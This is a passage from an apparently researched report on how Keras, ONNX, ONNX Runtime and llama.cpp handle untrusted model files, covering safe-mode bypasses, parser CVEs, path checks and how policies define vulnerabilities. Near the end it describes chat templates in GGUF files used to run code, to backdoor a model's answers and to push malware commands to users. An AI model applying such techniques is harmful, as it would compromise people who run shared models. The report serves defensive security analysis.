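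CVE-2026-12481 came from a smaller mistake. Some Keras functions rebuild a single layer or copy a model outside the normal loading process, where safe mode may not have been set. Version 3.14.0 treated the missing setting as "off" and accepted stored Lambda code. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) records that huntr assigned this number too, in July 2026. The security company Corgea compared source code across versions and found the same mistake in 3.14.1. Keras 3.15.0 treats safe mode as on unless the programmer has explicitly turned it off.

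Later that month, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) took this principle further. It concerns the layer that wraps PyTorch models, which could still load an unrestricted pickle if a program called it directly without setting safe mode. The advisory treats the lack of an "explicit unsafe opt-in" as the flaw. In 2025, HiddenLayer had called a direct call to the same layer "non‑standard usage" and concentrated on the more serious case of an ordinary user loading a file. By 2026, then, a Keras function could be considered vulnerable simply because it could run code from a file without an explicit request to do so.

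The number of advisories has grown accordingly. Excluding duplicates, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists one for 2024, seven for 2025 and eleven for 2026. TensorFlow's number fell, but both totals depend heavily on what the developers agree to count.

Several Keras advisories describe crafted weights files that could make Keras read other files on the user's computer. According to one, safe mode "does not cover weight I/O" (the reading and writing of weights). Version 3.13.2 nevertheless blocks links from weights files to outside files, so Keras now protects users against some attacks that safe mode was never designed to stop.

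Still, not every report counts as a vulnerability. huntr's *keras-team / keras* lists a $900 payment for the TFSMLayer report, but also many reports that the site closed as duplicates or spam. One reporter withdrew a submission about Lambda code running with safe mode off, which is documented behavior.

### A promise or extra protection?

The history of safe_mode supports the position of Google's team. After each fix closed one route, researchers found another through something the fix had left available. This is partly because a .keras file describes a complete model, so it must be able to use many kinds of Python object, some of which legitimately download files, read word lists from disk or load other models. Keras's developers can restrict these objects one at a time, but it is very hard to be sure they have found every dangerous combination. JFrog came to a similar conclusion in 2025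 and recommended sandboxes and scanning, because patching individual flaws would not be enough.

The claim that a safe mode is impossible in Python is too broad if it is meant to cover more than loaders like Keras's. PyTorch's weights_only is also in a Python library, but it has a much easier job because it accepts only a few kinds of data. It has had at least two serious failures, but its developers can describe fairly precisely what a file should be able to do and check for anything else. Digregorio and colleagues argue that the more a format can express, the more it gives an attacker to work with, whether the file uses pickle or plain JSON. On this view, the main problem with safe_mode is how much of Python it has to let the file use. PyTorch avoids much of that problem by making users get the model's code elsewhere.

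A hole in safe_mode can still be a vulnerability, even if safe_mode will always have holes. Web browsers routinely run untrusted code, and researchers regularly find ways to escape their restrictions. Browser developers treat those escapes as vulnerabilities because people depend on the restrictions. The same reasoning applies to a loading option if its developers have encouraged people to depend on it.

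Keras's developers promised safety by naming a loading option safe_mode, turning it on by default, and documenting code execution as a danger of turning it off. In a small survey, Digregorio and colleagues found that practitioners felt much more comfortable when safe_mode was on. PyTorch's developers made a stronger promise by naming weights_only as the acceptable way to load an untrusted checkpoint with their library. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) similarly treats saving a stranger's code before asking for the user's consent as a violation of a "security contract".

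The better objection to issuing CVEs for these flaws is that they may strengthen the belief that safe mode works. An entry that tells people to upgrade to version 3.11.0 can easily give the impression that 3.11.0 is safe, when HiddenLayer found another bypass in that very version. Many people do not upgrade in any case. Digregorio and colleagues looked at Keras downloads in the three weeks after version 3.9.0 came out with its first important fix. It was the most popular version, but the next two both dated from 2023, with about 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. (Automated systems may account for many of these, so they are not counts of people.)

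This justifies warning users about the limits of safe mode, but not ceasing to treat its failures as vulnerabilities. If Keras's developers had followed Google's decision on CVE-2025-9905, the option would have kept its reassuring name while people loading HDF5 files still had no protection or warning. Google's position would be more convincing if Keras had also renamed the option and documented that users should not rely on it for untrusted files.

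Developers can fix these flaws while admitting that more will probably appear. PyTorch's developers call weights_only secure only "to our knowledge", also recommend a sandbox for untrusted models, and still issue advisories when the option fails. Keras's developers have been just as willing to fix bypasses, but their description of safe_mode still gives users no reason to think they might need a sandbox too.

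## ONNX: a promise to parse untrusted files safely

PyTorch's developers can vouch for the safety of weights_only because it accepts so few kinds of data. ONNX's developers have tried to offer a similar assurance for a whole file format. An ONNX file stores a computation graph as well as weights, much like a SavedModel, but the developers want people to be able to open a stranger's file without risking memory corruption.

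ONNX (2026) set out this commitment in a Security Assurance Case, published to support its application for a best-practices badge from the Open Source Security Foundation. The current version, 1.2, dates from August 2026. ONNX's 2024 security policy gave an address for reporting vulnerabilities but no guidance on untrusted models.

### What the developers promise

According to the assurance case, the ONNX library "aims to provide memory-safe parsing of untrusted protobuf bytes". Protobuf is Google's format for storing structured data, and ONNX uses it for model files. Parsing is memory-safe if the library never reads or writes outside the memory it owns, whatever the file contains. The developers extend this aim to three things the library can do with a model it has read:

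- type and shape inference, which works out the number type and dimensions of each tensor in the graph without running it
- version conversion, which rewrites a model to fit an older or newer version of the operators
- validation, which compares a model with the ONNX standard

A bug that lets a crafted model corrupt memory during any of these steps therefore counts as a vulnerability, even if no legitimate model would trigger it. TensorFlow's developers would not count most such bugs as vulnerabilities, because they equate using an untrusted model with running untrusted code.

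The promise does not cover crafted models that use up the machine's memory or processor time, and the developers advise users to guard against these themselves. They also exclude the reference implementation, a Python program that executes ONNX models to show what the correct results should be, which they describe as "not yet considered safe for production use on untrusted inputs". The "yet" suggests that the program lacks testing rather than being unsafe in principle, and the developers' fuzzing does not cover it so far.

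A model can also pass validation even though some of its operations break the standard, because the developers offer validation on a "best-effort basis". Even a model that fully complies with the standard can be malicious, for instance by requiring far more memory than the machine has.

The promise also does not cover where a file came from. The developers addressed that separately by removing onnx.hub.load, a download function that let callers switch off its warning about untrusted sources, as GCVE's *GHSA-hqmj-h5c6-369m* (2026) records.

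### How the promise changed after February

A first draft of the ONNX assurance case is dated February 2026 (ONNX, 2026). The August version differs from it on several points that affect users.

| | February draft | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | A threat with medium impact and high likelihood | Out of scope |
| Validation during loading | On unless the caller turns it off | Only if the caller asks for it |
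| Unknown fields in a file | Rejected | Accepted and kept |
| Fuzzing | None yet | Early stage, covering most of the library |

The draft listed six threats, and denial of service was the only one the developers rated as highly likely. Six months later, they had placed its main form out of scope. Listing a threat doesn't promise protection from it, but someone reporting a crash in February could have cited the list in support, an argument that the August wording rules out.

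The developers do not explain the change. One good reason for it is that a small file can legitimately describe a very large model, and the library has no information about how much memory its user is willing to allocate. The program that calls the library is in a better position to set a limit.

The reversal on validation looks like the correction of a mistake. In the draft, the developers wrote that every model was validated when loaded. They now write that loading does not run the checker. The notes for version 1.22.0, which list the addition of the assurance case, include several changes to loading, but none removes automatic validation, so the library had probably never behaved as the draft described. A programmer who believed the draft might not have run the checker separately, leaving models unvalidated.

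The August version is narrower but describes the software better. It is also backed by more testing, as the developers now fuzz the model loader, the checker, shape inference, version conversion and the code that reads and writes external files.

### Why a restricted format need not count as code

The case for treating a TensorFlow graph as code depends on its ability to write files and contact other machines. An ONNX graph made from the standard operators can't do either, because those operators only do things like multiply matrices, resize images and compare text.

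An ONNX file also contains no Python objects and, unlike a pickle or a .keras configuration, no instructions for creating them. The ONNX library reads a description of a graph and does not need to call anything named in the file.

An ONNX graph is still a program in the sense that it can contain conditions and loops, and it can produce misleading answers or never finish. But it can only calculate, so an attacker who wants to read the user's documents or run commands has to find a flaw, such as a memory bug, in the software that handles the file.

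The developers also have less to defend than the maintainers of a full framework. Apart from the reference implementation, their library mainly reads, checks and rewrites models. For example, it has to work out that multiplying a 3-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-5 matrix gives a 3-by-5 matrix, but it doesn't have to multiply them.

The ONNX library contains a lot of C++ and will always have some memory bugs, so it is sensible for users to run it in a sandbox, but this advice doesn't settle what the developers owe them. Image libraries have had many memory bugs too, and few people conclude that a photograph should count as a program. TensorFlow's developers take responsibility for bugs in reading PNG files from strangers.

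One bug from 2026 shows the practical difference. Gemm, ONNX's operator for general matrix multiplication, should receive matrices with two dimensions. When the library converted a model to an older version of the operators, it looked up both dimensions without checking that they existed. A crafted model could supply a tensor with fewer dimensions and make the library read past the end of the dimension list. According to the CVE Program's *ONNX* (2026), the bug could crash the process and was present in every version from 1.3.0 until 1.22.0.

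This flaw, CVE-2026-63632, has a severity score of only 3.3. TensorFlow's developers would probably dismiss an equivalent report, since no production model would contain such a Gemm operation. ONNX's developers fixed it and published an advisory, as their promise about version conversion requires.

OSV's *CVE-2026-14647* (2026) lists a similar out-of-bounds read in shape inference with an even lower score, 2.1 under a newer version of the scoring system. OSV's *CVE-2026-44512* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a crafted model makes version conversion follow a null pointer and crash. The attacker can only cause a denial of service. But the developers exclude only resource exhaustion, which is not what causes this crash, so it seems to fall within their promise.

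These bugs are mild, but they show that ONNX does not yet fully meet its developers' aim of parsing untrusted files safely. Systematic fuzzing of TensorFlow produced hundreds of reports over several years. ONNX's developers have only just begun this work, and the notes for version 1.22.0 already list more than a dozen fixes for malformed models, including one for functions that call each other in a circle until the program runs out of stack space. More reports of this kind are likely.

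### Models that refer to other files

Safe parsing does not help much if the library then opens the wrong file. Large ONNX models often keep their weights in separate files as "external data", partly because a single protobuf message cannot exceed 2 gigabytes. For each tensor stored this way, the model gives a location and can also give an offset (where the data begin) and a length.

Whoever makes the model chooses the location, so a crafted model could name a private file elsewhere on the computer, and the library would read it in as if it contained weights. HiddenLayer demonstrated this in 2024. ONNX's developers had already tried to clean up suspicious paths, but they removed dangerous characters only from the start of the path. HiddenLayer used a path that began with an ordinary folder name and then led back out of that folder, and the model loaded a password into a tensor.

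The attacker still has to get the tensor back. That is difficult if the victim only loads the model on a laptop, but much easier if a website converts uploaded models and returns the results.

The developers now promise that the library will not follow a location outside the model's own directory. ONNX's *External Data Security* describes the four checks they have built to keep this promise. When reading external data, the library runs three of them before opening the file.

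The library first checks whether the path leads to a file inside the model's directory. To find where it leads, the library follows any symbolic links (files that redirect to another location) and resolves each "..", which moves up a folder. This stops HiddenLayer's attack, absolute paths, and folders that are links to somewhere outside the directory.

Next, the library rejects the file if the last part of the path is a symbolic link. This check overlaps with the first, but the developers keep it partly because it gives a clearer error message.

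Hard links need a different check. A hard link is a second name for an existing file, so it looks like an ordinary file and has no redirection to follow. An attacker who could place one in the model's directory could make a sensitive file appear to belong there. The library therefore refuses any file that has more than one name.

The library makes the remaining check when it opens the file, because another program could replace a harmless file with a link after the earlier checks. On recent versions of Linux, the library opens the file with an instruction to the operating system to refuse any path that contains a link or leaves the directory. On older systems, it opens the file without following a link at the end of the path, then compares what it opened with what it had checked. It also counts the hard links again.

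When saving external data, the library uses only the first check and the secure opening step, because the file may not exist yet. GCVE's *VA-26-233-01* describes a flaw in earlier versions, CVE-2026-49114, in which the library took a path from the model and opened it for writing without adequate protection from this kind of swap. An attacker could use this flaw to change a file, which is often worse than reading one.

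The developers added these checks in stages. After the 2024 bypass, researchers found that symbolic links could still lead the library outside the directory, and that hard links got past the check for symbolic links. OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026) records the hard-link flaw, which the developers fixed in version 1.21.0 along with the others. Keras's safe_mode has a similar history, in which each fix left another route open. But ONNX's developers have a much narrower problem. They need to determine whether a file belongs to the model's directory, and the operating system can help them do that.

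Link attacks are also harder to carry out than a crafted path. The model file can't create a link by itself, so the attacker has to get one into the directory, perhaps inside an archive that the victim unpacks. Estimates of the danger vary widely. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) gives a score of 8.7 to a flaw involving symbolic links and assumes that no user has to do anything. OSV's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) gives 5.5 to a very similar flaw and assumes that somebody has to open the file on their own machine. (The two scores also come from different versions of the scoring system.)

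Strict checks can hinder honest users. Hugging Face's download cache stores files behind symbolic links, and the developers of Microsoft's ONNX Runtime engine added support for external data in that cache in version 1.24.2. A related library, onnx-ir, is less strict. According to ONNX's documentation, it permits symbolic links that stay inside the directory so that several models can share weights.

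It also explains that onnx-ir skips every check unless the programmer sets a base directory, and none is set by default. The developers consider this reasonable because a programmer who builds a model in code controls the paths. They tell anyone loading an untrusted model to set the directory. Someone who knows only the main library's promise could easily miss this step.

### A length of nine petabytes

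A model also contains details about external data other than its location. In April 2026, the developers published CVE-2026-34445, which concerns those other details.

A model stores these details as pairs of text, such as "length" and a number. During ordinary loading, versions of the library before 1.21.0 took the name in each pair and set a property of that name on a Python object, without checking that the name was an expected one or that the value made sense.

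OSV's *GHSA-538c-55jv-c5g9* (2026) gives the example of a model with a declared length of 9 petabytes, or nine million gigabytes. Even if the data file were tiny, the library would try to reserve that much memory, and the program would crash or freeze. An attacker could also set special Python properties that determine an object's type, causing code that used the object later to mishandle it.

The advisory also warns that a negative offset could expose parts of a file that the library was not supposed to read. ONNX explains more convincingly that a negative offset only causes an error, while a negative length makes Python read to the end of the file. This removes a limit on how much the library reads, but does not by itself give access to a different file.

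The developers fixed the flaw with three checks:

1. The library accepts only five names (location, offset, length, checksum and basepath) and ignores any other with a warning. A model can no longer set arbitrary properties.
2. The offset and length must be whole numbers and cannot be negative. This gives the user an early error and prevents the unlimited read.
3. Immediately before reading, the library compares both figures with the real size of the data file. The offset plus the length cannot be greater than that size.

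The third check prevents the crash. If a data file is 1,024 bytes long and the offset is 512, the length specified in the model can be at most 512 bytes. The developers call this check "the critical safety net" because it works even if somebody builds a model that avoids the first two. It doesn't help if the data file really is enormous, because the user still needs enough memory to load it.

GitHub assigned the CVE and gave it a severity score of 8.6. Debian's *CVE-2026-34445* calls it a "Minor issue" and lists the ONNX packages in three releases as still vulnerable. GitHub scored it as an attack over the network that needs no action by a user, which fits a server that automatically loads uploaded models. Debian's rating fits a person who opens the same file on a laptop and loses some time and perhaps some unsaved work.

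Under the August scope, the same report would probably not count as a vulnerability, or at least its most dramatic part would not. The developers now exclude resource exhaustion, which covers reserving petabytes of memory. They do include external data, but they promise only that the library will stay within the model's directory, and a false length doesn't break that promise.

The other parts of the report are harder to classify. Changing the type of a Python object is an obvious programming error, but it does not necessarily corrupt memory. The developers' document on external data says that no current code uses unknown properties, and describes them as a future risk. A negative length can cause too much of a file to be read, but the model is still allowed to use that file. A reporter would have to show that one of these problems corrupts memory or gives access to a file outside the directory.

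The developers would very likely fix the bug anyway. A September 2026 copy of ONNX's *External Data Security*, from after the new scope came out, still includes all three checks, and the fuzzing tests cover false offsets and lengths. So the developers defend against some attacks that they do not promise to stop. This is reasonable for a library with few maintainers, but it means that a server operator probably won't get an advisory for the next crash, even though this one should stay fixed.

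### ONNX Runtime is a separate project

The assurance case covers the ONNX library and its Python package. To get predictions from a model, people usually need another program, often Microsoft's ONNX Runtime. In the February draft, ONNX's developers listed ONNX Runtime as a separate project that the document did not cover. If someone inspects a stranger's model with the ONNX library and then runs it in ONNX Runtime, the developers' promise covers only the inspection.

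A bug in the engine that reads an ONNX file can undo the format's safety advantages. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Heap-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes one in TensorRT, NVIDIA's engine, which also reads ONNX files. TensorRT copied data from the file into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the data's length, so an attacker could use a crafted model to run code. NVIDIA treated this as a vulnerability and released a fix.

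Microsoft's position is less clear. In its documentation on custom operators and its release notes, Microsoft gives no explicit rule on untrusted models, and it neither promises memory-safe parsing nor tells users to treat a model as code. Yet it encourages developers to use other people's models. Its guide to Windows ML, a system for running models on Windows, points them to the thousands of ONNX models on Hugging Face.

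The bugs Microsoft's developers choose to fix give a better idea of their views. The release notes for ONNX Runtime 1.24.3 list four "Security Fixes", all for reading or writing outside allocated memory. One concerns "maliciously crafted" LoRA adapters, small files of extra weights that adjust a larger model. This is good evidence that the developers take malicious files seriously. The other three are more ambiguous because they fix bugs in individual operators, and an attacker might be able to trigger some of those bugs through the input to a legitimate model. TensorFlow's developers might also accept a report of a bug that can be triggered that way.

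The strongest evidence is a change to the loader for .ort files, ONNX Runtime's own model format. *Harden ORT FlatBuffer model loader against malformed buffers* describes the change as a defense against crafted files. The loader now calculates a tensor's expected size in bytes from its shape and number type, and rejects the file if the actual data are a different size. This check would have caught the altered GPT-2 header. The loader also no longer relies on a figure in the file that could make it reserve too much memory, so Microsoft's developers are defending against at least one kind of resource exhaustion that ONNX's developers exclude from their promise.

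Other fixes have less consistent labels. The security company Aikido reports in *Microsoft.ML.OnnxRuntime is vulnerable to Path Traversal* (2026) that ONNX Runtime also let models refer to external data outside their directory until version 1.24.1. Aikido listed the flaw before it had a CVE. The fix missed models that a program had already read into memory. The developers closed that gap in version 1.24.3. They called it a security concern in ONNX Runtime's *Fix validation for external data paths for models loaded from bytes*, but listed it as an ordinary bug fix in the release notes.

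The release notes for ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 list many memory fixes under "Security and Reliability Hardening". The developers warn that a language model wrote the notes and that they verified only the list of contributors, so the heading is weak evidence of how Microsoft classifies the bugs. The fixes themselves also don't establish whether Microsoft would assign a CVE for a crash that only a crafted model can cause.

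The argument for ONNX's safety depends on a fixed list of operators, but a model may also name custom operators that are not in the standard. ONNX Runtime's *Custom operators* explains that a programmer supplies the code for such an operator, usually as a compiled library, and registers the library with the application. The model file can't include or register the library. However, if a stranger offers a model together with the library it needs, installing the library means running the stranger's code, and the documentation doesn't warn about this.

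Even a trustworthy custom operator can expand what a model file can do. Microsoft's documentation describes one that takes a complete OpenVINO model, stored as data in the ONNX file, and passes it to OpenVINO, a different engine, to load and run. An application that registers this operator and accepts ONNX files from strangers also lets them send files to OpenVINO's loader.

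## llama.cpp: sandbox the model, but report the parser bug

A GGUF file offers an attacker even less to work with than an ONNX file, because it contains no computation graph. *The New Frontier of Security* (2025), from Google's open-source security team, recommends GGUF for sharing weights with metadata because the format does not include executable code.

llama.cpp's developers could therefore have made a promise like ONNX's. Instead, they give users much the same advice as TensorFlow's developers, which is to run untrusted models in a sandbox. But they also accept vulnerability reports about the code that reads GGUF files, and they have published advisories for bugs that only a crafted file can trigger.

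### "Always", but "not binary"

In llama.cpp's security policy, the developers tell users to "always execute untrusted models within a secure, isolated environment", such as a container or virtual machine. They say this helps protect the system from "potentially malicious code", but they don't explain where in a GGUF file such code would be.

llama.cpp's security policy defines untrusted models broadly, as those from unknown developers or those "utilizing data obtained from unknown sources". Few companies publish a full list of their training data, so the second criterion would cover most popular models, including official releases from well-known laboratories.

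In a note below the advice, the developers write that a model's trustworthiness "is not binary" and that users must choose a level of caution to suit the model, the use and their tolerance for risk. This fits poorly with the word "always" in the advice. The most sensible way to combine the two is probably to sandbox a stranger's upload every time and to use judgement about a release from a known laboratory.

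For people who can't use a sandbox, the developers recommend comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with a known-good value. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since its maker published it, but a dishonest maker can publish a malicious file with a correct hash.

### Two readings of one bug report

The developers list four parts of the project in which they consider vulnerabilities valid:

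- the core library, which loads models and their vocabularies
- ggml, the tensor library, which contains the GGUF parser
- gguf-py, a Python package for reading and writing GGUF files
- the server, apart from its web interface, its experimental features, features not recommended for untrusted environments, and bugs that can lead to denial of service

Directly below the list, they add that "none of the topics under Using llama.cpp securely are considered vulnerabilities". The first of those topics is untrusted models.

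Suppose somebody reports that a crafted GGUF file makes the parser write past the end of a block of memory. The faulty code is in ggml, so the list covers it. But the victim has to load an untrusted model outside a sandbox, which the developers warn against, so they could also cite that warning and close the report.

The first reading is stronger. A parser's main outside input is the file, so covering a parser while rejecting every bug that needs a malformed file would make little sense. This is especially true of gguf-py, which exists to handle these files. The excluded "topics" can reasonably mean the general risk of using a malicious model, rather than specific programming errors in llama.cpp. Still, reporters have to work this out themselves because the policy lacks a sentence that could have settled it.

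It is less clear whether crashes count as vulnerabilities. The developers exclude denial of service only for the server, which implies that a crash in the parser counts. *Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation (Reachable Assertion DoS)*, a report that its author posted on Hugging Face, describes a crash caused by a 96-byte file that declares a tensor of about 2 terabytes. When llama.cpp fails to reserve that much memory, an assertion shuts down the whole process. A program built on llama.cpp cannot catch the error, so one upload could stop a service that loads its customers' models.

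The file doesn't corrupt memory, and the author admits that reviewers might see the shutdown as intentional. ONNX's developers explicitly exclude this kind of failure. The list in llama.cpp's policy appears to include it, though perhaps only because nobody thought to extend the server's exception to the other three parts.

Even that exception is loosely worded. Most memory corruption "can lead to" a crash, so a strict reader could use the exception to exclude the server's worst bugs. In CVE-2026-21869, for example, a negative number in a request made the server write outside its memory. The bug report in Debian's *llama.cpp* (2026) lists this flaw as "important". The developers presumably mean to exclude only bugs that can at worst stop the server.

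### Advice written for other kinds of model

Some of the ambiguity probably comes from wording that llama.cpp shares with other projects. The sentence that excludes the secure-use topics is almost identical to one in PyTorch's policy. It makes more sense there, because PyTorch's developers also state that models are programs.

llama.cpp's advice about servers shared by several customers closely follows TensorFlow's. Both policies cover the same concerns, including isolation between customers, one model exhausting the machine, and the risk of running code that other customers provide. TensorFlow's developers write that there are currently no good ways to detect malicious models, and llama.cpp's write that there are "no reliable methods" to do so. Both teams recommend a sandbox in response.

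llama.cpp's developers also warn that a malicious user might send "graphs to execute under another tenant's identity". Customers of a TensorFlow service really do supply graphs, but a GGUF file doesn't contain one. The passage therefore most likely came from TensorFlow's policy, either directly or through another project that had copied it.

The warning about graphs does apply to llama.cpp's RPC server, which lets several machines share the work of running a model and executes computations that other machines send to it. According to Crucible's *Known CVEs*, part of the documentation for a tool that fuzzes GGUF software, this server has no authentication. But someone who only downloads a GGUF file doesn't send anyone a graph. The shared wording suggests that models are code but gives no reason that applies to GGUF.

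### The revision of January 2026

On 11 January 2026, the developers merged ngxson's *security* (2026), a proposed change to the policy. Its stated purpose was to "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". Debian's archive has copies of the policy from before and after, in builds 7593 and 8064 of llama.cpp. (Other small edits may have come between them.)

The older copy doesn't list the code it covers. It excludes the secure-use topics in the same way, but asks anyone who finds a vulnerability "in this project" to report it privately and allow at least 90 days for a fix.

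The newer copy keeps the private reports and the 90 days but adds the list. Problems elsewhere in the project, such as in its example programs, now go to the public issue tracker. Reporters must also supply a working demonstration of the flaw. The older policy allowed people to use AI to find bugs and write reports if they disclosed it and reviewed the results by hand, while the newer one rejects reports written entirely by AI. The developers describe themselves as volunteers, and these rules would all reduce the number of reports they have to read.

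The revision did not change the advice to users. Despite its title, it arguably made the developers' responsibility for crafted GGUF files clearer. In December 2025, someone reporting a parser bug could cite only the general invitation against the exclusion of untrusted models. By February, they could point to a list that named the parser's directory.

llama.cpp's developers narrowed their policy mainly according to where a bug is, whereas TensorFlow's developers did so according to what an attacker needs to control, which excluded bugs that require a crafted model.

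They seem to have gone further since then. The report on the 96-byte file describes llama.cpp's private reporting programme as disabled, and quotes instructions that emails "will be ignored" and that people should submit patches as public pull requests. The report is undated, but it mentions an advisory from March 2026, so it is more recent than the January revision.

Another report, *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* (2026), gives weaker support. On 18 July 2026, Gabriel Corona described a flaw in the server's web interface and said he had filed it as a public issue because the project's security instructions asked for this. But he may have been following the January policy, which already directed web interface problems to the public tracker.

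If private reporting has ended, the parser may still be covered, but a reporter can no longer give the developers 90 days' notice. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, makes a general case for worrying less about secrecy. He argues that attackers can now find the same bugs with AI, and that the hard part is working out which reports are real.

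That fairly describes the problem facing a few volunteers. But llama.cpp's code also runs inside other programs, including Ollama and LM Studio, and attackers can use a public patch to find the flaw before those programs have included the fix.

### Which GGUF bugs the developers accepted

The developers were fixing bugs triggered by crafted files long before they published a list. In January 2024, researchers at the data company Databricks told them that the parser did too little checking of its input. According to Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, the developers received the report on 23 January and had patches in place by 29 January. Researchers at Cisco Talos independently found five flaws the same month. In some, the file declared so many tensors or metadata entries that the parser miscalculated how much memory to reserve.

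The table lists the main flaws that a crafted GGUF file can trigger, with details from Crucible and OSV.

| Flaw | Published | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five found by Cisco Talos | February 2024 | 8.8 each | January 2024 |
| CVE-2025-49847 | 17 June 2025 | 8.8 | build b5662 |
| CVE-2025-53630 | 10 July 2025 | 8.9 | July 2025 |
| CVE-2026-27940 | March 2026 | no score listed | build b8146 |
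| CVE-2026-33298 | March 2026 | no score listed | build b7824 |

OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) describes an overflow in the code that loads a model's vocabulary, the list of word fragments that the model can read and write. An attacker has to supply the model file, because the vocabulary inside it triggers the overflow.

OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* describes a tokenizer flaw from about the same time. The tokenizer splits a user's text into those fragments, and an attacker only needed to send it carefully chosen text. TensorFlow's developers would probably accept a report of a similar flaw if the reporter could exploit it through an ordinary model, but they probably wouldn't accept a report of one like the vocabulary flaw. llama.cpp's developers fixed both flaws, and both have CVEs.

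CVE-2025-53630 was a flaw in the parser itself, which adds up the sizes of all the tensors. A crafted file could make the total too large for the program to store, so it wrapped round to a small number and the parser reserved too little memory. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) links the flaw to an advisory and to the change that fixed it. The flaw's severity score, like that of ONNX's false-length flaw, fits a server that loads uploaded files automatically.

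The fix protected one calculation, but another in the same function could still overflow in the same way, and this became CVE-2026-27940. According to Crucible, an attacker could write at least 528 bytes of chosen data beyond the reserved memory. In CVE-2026-33298, the function that calculates the size of a single tensor could also overflow, returning 4 megabytes for a tensor of several exabytes, so the check added by the first fix used the wrong size.

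CVE-2026-27940 is the best evidence of how the developers read their own policy. The narrowed text was already in build 8064, before the fix arrived in build 8146. The developers fixed the bug, and it has an advisory and a CVE, even though they could have replied that nobody should load an untrusted model outside a sandbox. So the revision did not stop them from accepting reports about crafted GGUF files.

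They have treated the RPC server similarly. Their secure-use advice tells people not to use it on an untrusted network. Yet its code is part of ggml, and Crucible lists four flaws in the server with advisories, three of them rated 9.8. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes another from November 2026, rated 9.3 and fixed in build b12658. A bug in covered code can evidently get a fix and a CVE even when it affects a use they advise against.

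The developers seem less willing to treat a simple crash as a vulnerability. All eleven GGUF parser flaws in Crucible's list involve some kind of overflow. In March 2026 the developers fixed a division by zero in the RPC code, which could only crash the program, without a CVE. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) covers a crash in the GGUF reader, with a score of 7.5, but MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, assigned the CVE number. The written policy doesn't distinguish between crashes and memory corruption in the parser.

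Reports of memory corruption don't always lead to a fix. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) describe how the developers closed several of their advisories without fixes, and the researchers got CVE numbers from a company called VulnCheck instead.

*ggml-org llama.cpp Vulnerabilities* lists 13 CVEs for llama.cpp since 2024, with an average severity of 7.6. TensorFlow has far more, but that does not show that llama.cpp is safer, since Crucible describes GGUF as the least fuzzed of the common model formats.

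The repeated failures in one short piece of code are a good argument for the sandbox. Crucible attributes them to a habit of fixing the reported calculation and leaving similar ones nearby unfixed. But they are also a good reason to keep accepting reports because, as with ONNX, each bug gave an attacker something the format did not already allow. Many of the people at risk also use llama.cpp only as a hidden part of another program and have no reason to read its security policy.

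### When a chat template becomes code

The only part of a GGUF file that resembles a program is its Jinja chat template, which the runtime fills in with the conversation whenever the user sends a message. What a template can do depends on the software that renders it. Jinja began as a Python library for building web pages, and its ordinary mode assumes the programmer trusts the template. In this mode, a template can use the simple values it receives to reach the Python objects behind them and, through those, functions that run commands on the computer. Jinja also has a sandboxed mode for untrusted templates.

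llama-cpp-python, a separate project that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, chose the ordinary mode. If the programmer had not selected a chat format and the library did not recognise the one in the file, it took the template from the GGUF metadata and rendered it without restrictions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* (2026) explains that a crafted template could therefore run any code the attacker wanted. The code ran when somebody chatted with the model, so a scan that only loaded the file might have missed it.

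The flaw affected versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 and has a severity score of 9.6, higher than that of any parser bug in the table. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* credits Patrick Peng with discovering it in 2024. An attacker could exploit it without corrupting memory, and even a GGUF parser with no bugs would have passed the template along.

Google's description of GGUF as a format without executable code therefore holds only if the software reading the file treats the metadata as data. llama-cpp-python's developers had in effect made GGUF a code format for their users, until they fixed the problem in version 0.2.72. llama.cpp's developers could not have prevented it by improving their parser, and they can't promise much about GGUF files in general because they control only one of the programs that open them.

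llama.cpp now has its own template engine in C++, which gives a template no Python objects to reach. It can still have ordinary bugs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18581* (2026) describes a malformed template that makes the engine shut down, with a severity of only 1.9, and notes that the developers had not responded to a report on the public tracker. The engine is in a directory called "common", which the January list leaves out. A reporter who found memory corruption there would apparently have to disclose it in public too, even though the template comes from the same untrusted file as the tensors.

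A template can also do harm without running any code. Pillar Security showed that an altered template can change a model's answers to selected requests while the weights stay exactly as they were. Attackers have since used templates in real campaigns. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned nearly 3.3 million public model repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. (The title calls these victims, but a download does not show that anybody's computer was infected.)

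In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely after the last tensor in the GGUF file, where it did nothing by itself. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model printed a command to unpack the program, hoping the user would run it. This attack requires no bug in llama.cpp, so there is nothing in the parser to fix. Sandboxing the model would not help if the user copied the command and ran it outside the sandbox.

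## Who decides whether a crafted-model crash gets a CVE

llama.cpp's developers can close a bug report, but they can't keep the bug out of the CVE catalogue. Organisations outside a project can assign CVE numbers too, and the catalogue's rules give a reporter several ways to continue after the developers have refused.

### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also includes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

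A crash can meet the first part of this definition without any memory corruption, because the rules list reduced availability as an example of a security impact. People disagree about crafted models mainly because of the second part. TensorFlow's developers would say that a user who loads a stranger's SavedModel has allowed the model's maker to stop the process, so a crash violates no policy. ONNX's developers promise memory-safe parsing, so an out-of-bounds read in their parser violates an explicit policy.

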